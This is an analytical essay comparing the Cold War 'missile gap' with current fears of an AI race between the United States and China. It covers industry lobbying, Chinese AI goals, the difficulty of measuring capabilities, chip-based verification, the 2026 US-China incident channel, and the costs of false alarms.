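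The history is mostly sound. The article repeats Ellsberg's claim that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union exactly four ICBMs. Four was close to the true number, but the estimate was higher. The article's suggestion that better intelligence could have delayed the development of ICBMs is doubtful, because the Air Force had made its first two ICBMs urgent projects by 1955. The part about AI has held up less well. China is still not ahead, but Chinese models have come within months of the best American ones despite the American advantage in chips.

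RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), by the engineer Christopher Mouton, takes its title from a joke in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which Americans planning to survive a nuclear war underground worry that the Soviet Union will have better mine shafts. Mouton lists six modern "gaps" with China, including AI, hypersonic missiles and cobalt. He objects that Americans treat every shortfall as a threat to national survival, though he does not call any of the gaps imaginary, and he wants Americans to work out which kinds of superiority matter for security. By that standard, a Chinese gain in chatbot ratings should worry Washington less than a gain in hacking ability.

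*Do We Have an AI Gap*, a reply to Senator Dave McCormick's warnings about Chinese AI, argues that by the time historians questioned the missile gap, the money had been spent and the policies were entrenched. The government itself dropped the claim of a gap in 1961, long before historians examined it. But the policies did prove hard to undo, since Kennedy went ahead with most of his additional Minuteman missiles after estimates of the Soviet force had fallen sharply.

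### Who gains from alarm

During the missile gap, the Air Force, its missile makers and Democrats running for office all stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar charge against technology companies. The article draws on a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and two others. They argue that companies have used the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation.

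Their examples include Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

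The case most like the missile gap dates from 2017. According to the *New Yorker*, which Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 1958, Thomas Lanphier of Convair similarly told the CIA about hidden Soviet missile tests, but an investigation found none.

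Rendall and colleagues also compare the AI lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the policy exaggerated foreign threats. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using the "pretense of an AI arms race" to discard established safety thresholds.

The companies do not appear to have answered the 2026 paper directly, but their public statements amount to a defence that the danger is real. OpenAI says American AI must prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. If they are right, profiting from the warning does not count against it. Transformer's author accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere.

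The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. This conflict makes a single industry campaign unlikely, but it supports the narrower complaint that people can use the race to justify almost any policy. A group's interest in a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. In 1960 the Army and Navy had reasons to want low estimates of Soviet missiles, and theirs were closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

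In the 1950s, the CIA could check Lanphier's claim against its own count of Soviet missile tests. But most of the published evidence on distillation comes from the companies that complain about it, which makes their interest more troubling. The government depends less on them for measuring the lead, because CAISI tests Chinese models itself.

### Whether the rival is ahead

In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many ICBMs as the United States. Few people claim a comparable lead for Chinese AI models, which published estimates put two to ten months behind American ones. The fear is that China will catch up. This fear can last much longer than the fear that a rival is ahead, because a good count can refute a claimed lead, as it did in 1961, but can't rule out that a rival may catch up later.

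It is also unclear what China is racing towards. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Some evidence for this contrast comes from Transformer, which reports that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer also reports that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require.

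This is better evidence of what the Chinese government has done than of what it intends. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could change its mind or keep a project secret. Official statements about strategic technology can mislead, as Khrushchev's boasts did, and modest statements can mislead too.

American analysts have a record of assuming that rivals share their goals. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) says that in 1955 they forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960 because they expected Moscow to copy the American force. A writer in Transformer thinks that Americans have similarly projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China.

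Such an assumption can lead analysts to underestimate a threat as well as overestimate one. While American agencies were overestimating Soviet ICBMs, they underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe. Today, the underestimated threat might be China's everyday use of AI. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China is probably ahead in such use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and China accounts for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide. The robot figure is weak evidence about AI, since many industrial robots use little of it. But if the argument is right, Americans who watch only the best models are judging China's progress by the wrong measure.

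### Whether anyone can see the capability

In 2020 Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, argued that a country could benefit from pretending to have advanced AI. Her essay appeared in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*. A navy proves that it has ships by sending them to foreign ports, she wrote, but a software demonstration may secretly rely on people to do the work. Some start-ups had already passed off human workers as chatbots that scheduled meetings. Rivals who were fooled might spend heavily to match an ability that nobody had, which is close to what Khrushchev achieved with his missiles.

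Cummings's low opinion of AI is now out of date, and her warning applies poorly to the best-known Chinese models because their developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough chips can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and give it a new problem on computers disconnected from the internet, so that no hidden team can help it. The equivalent during the missile gap would have been Khrushchev giving foreign governments R-7s to launch. This difference does more to rule out a simple bluff than any other difference between the missile gap and the present fear.

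Tests of published models still leave much uncertain. Rendall and colleagues write that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the security executive Carlos Perez adds that China has models that are not public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it seems.

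Even a perfect measurement of the AI gap would not show how much it would matter in a conflict. The window of vulnerability is a better comparison here than the missile gap, because the dispute over the window was about what Soviet missiles could achieve, not how many there were. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing to them. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the concern that a gap could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence depends. The argument about delay is more convincing for tanks and aircraft than for cyberattacks, which a small group could carry out with a new model almost at once.

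### Correcting a mistake

The large overestimates of Soviet ICBMs lasted almost four years, from late 1957 to September 1961. A mistake about a published AI model should last only weeks. Independent testers ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro within a month after its weights were released. But AI changes much faster than missile forces did, so even a brief error could matter.

Satellites ended the missile gap because launch sites were large, took more than a year to build and were easy to recognise once analysts knew the layout. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several conclude that governments would find it easier to check hardware than software. One, by Baker, argues that with enough preparation, using chips to verify an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear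 verification governments have already managed. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controls on chips may be much less effective once a developer releases a model's weights.

The two governments could also correct some of each other's mistakes by talking. After Trump and Xi met at a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it is not clear what kind of incident would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also plan to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel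 for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either government how far ahead the other was, just as the Cold War hotline did not reveal how many missiles each side had. Exchanging testing methods is more promising, because it could help each government interpret the other's results. But both arrangements depend on what the two sides choose to reveal, whereas the Corona satellites collected information without Soviet permission. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks before the summit did not cover chip export controls, although chips are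 the easiest part of AI to count.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* recommends Cold War arms control as the precedent to follow. That precedent may be hard to follow, because when the two superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, each could already count the other's silos from space. AI negotiators do not yet have anything they can count as reliably.

### Whether the response provokes the rival

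A mistaken fear of a race could start a real one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan for "global dominance" in AI made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

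The dates suggest that the American chip controls had a more limited effect. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the Biden administration did not impose its broad controls until October 2022. The controls therefore did not create China's ambition, though they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to use Chinese chips. Hines similarly concluded that American actions during the Cold War influenced the technology the Soviet Union pursued more than the number of weapons it built.

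Talk of a race has not prevented negotiations. Trump agreed to the September dialogue even though he had said that the main thing in AI is to beat China.

### The cost of being wrong

A fear can be worth acting on even if it is probably mistaken. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss from ignoring a real danger, and W the cost of responding to a false one. If the response would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

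p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L).

If complacency would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of danger is enough to justify acting. The Bulletin's article accepts this kind of reasoning about 1942. In its account, Germany was not going to build an atomic bomb, but American scientists had little intelligence about the German program and were right to start work on their own bomb.

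In the missile gap, a false alarm mostly wasted money, though having more missiles ready to fire also added some risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence could do much more harm, because developers in a hurry might lose control of what they build. If that would be as bad as losing to China, racing makes sense only if the danger from China is more likely than not. The argument that it is better to be safe than sorry then no longer favours alarm.

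Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control of AI was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that its government would then care enough about safety to slow down. Their second objection is more serious, because a government with a lead does not have to use it cautiously.

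The balance also depends on the response to the alarm. Better protection for model weights is fairly cheap and would help against criminals even if China never caught up. Keeping bombers on alert in the late 1950s was similarly useful whatever the Soviet Union built. Skipping safety tests to save a few weeks has no such benefit if the alarm is false.

### Limits of the comparison

The evidence that Chinese companies have copied from American models is far stronger than the evidence for a missile gap was. It does not show how much the copying helped, but few people outside the Chinese government deny that it happened. A better nuclear precedent is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which was real and successful. Hatz summarises a study by Ord, who concluded from that case that even an AI project with wartime security would leak its key ideas and that rivals would stay close behind. The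 Bulletin's article adds that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly if the United States had not hurried to build one first. If AI is similar, the leader in a race also speeds up its rivals.

AI also has many uses beyond weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) finds that military AI did not meet the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries because of their rivalry. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI spending more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but only to $1.8 billion, a tiny part of the defence budget. The Gaither panel's most urgent proposals would have cost about a tenth of the defence budget every year.

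Private companies are spending far more, and they would build many of their data centres even without any fear of China. A false alarm about AI might therefore waste less public money than the missile gap did. But a country that did fall behind in AI could lose ground in medicine, manufacturing and science as well as in war, and nuclear deterrence would not protect it from that.

The missile scares are weakest as a basis for prediction. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case, and two scares that involved some of the same people are not much better evidence than one. Writers who collect false "gaps" also leave out the times when the rival did more than expected. In 1963, after the missile gap had been discredited, American agencies forecast far fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union later built.
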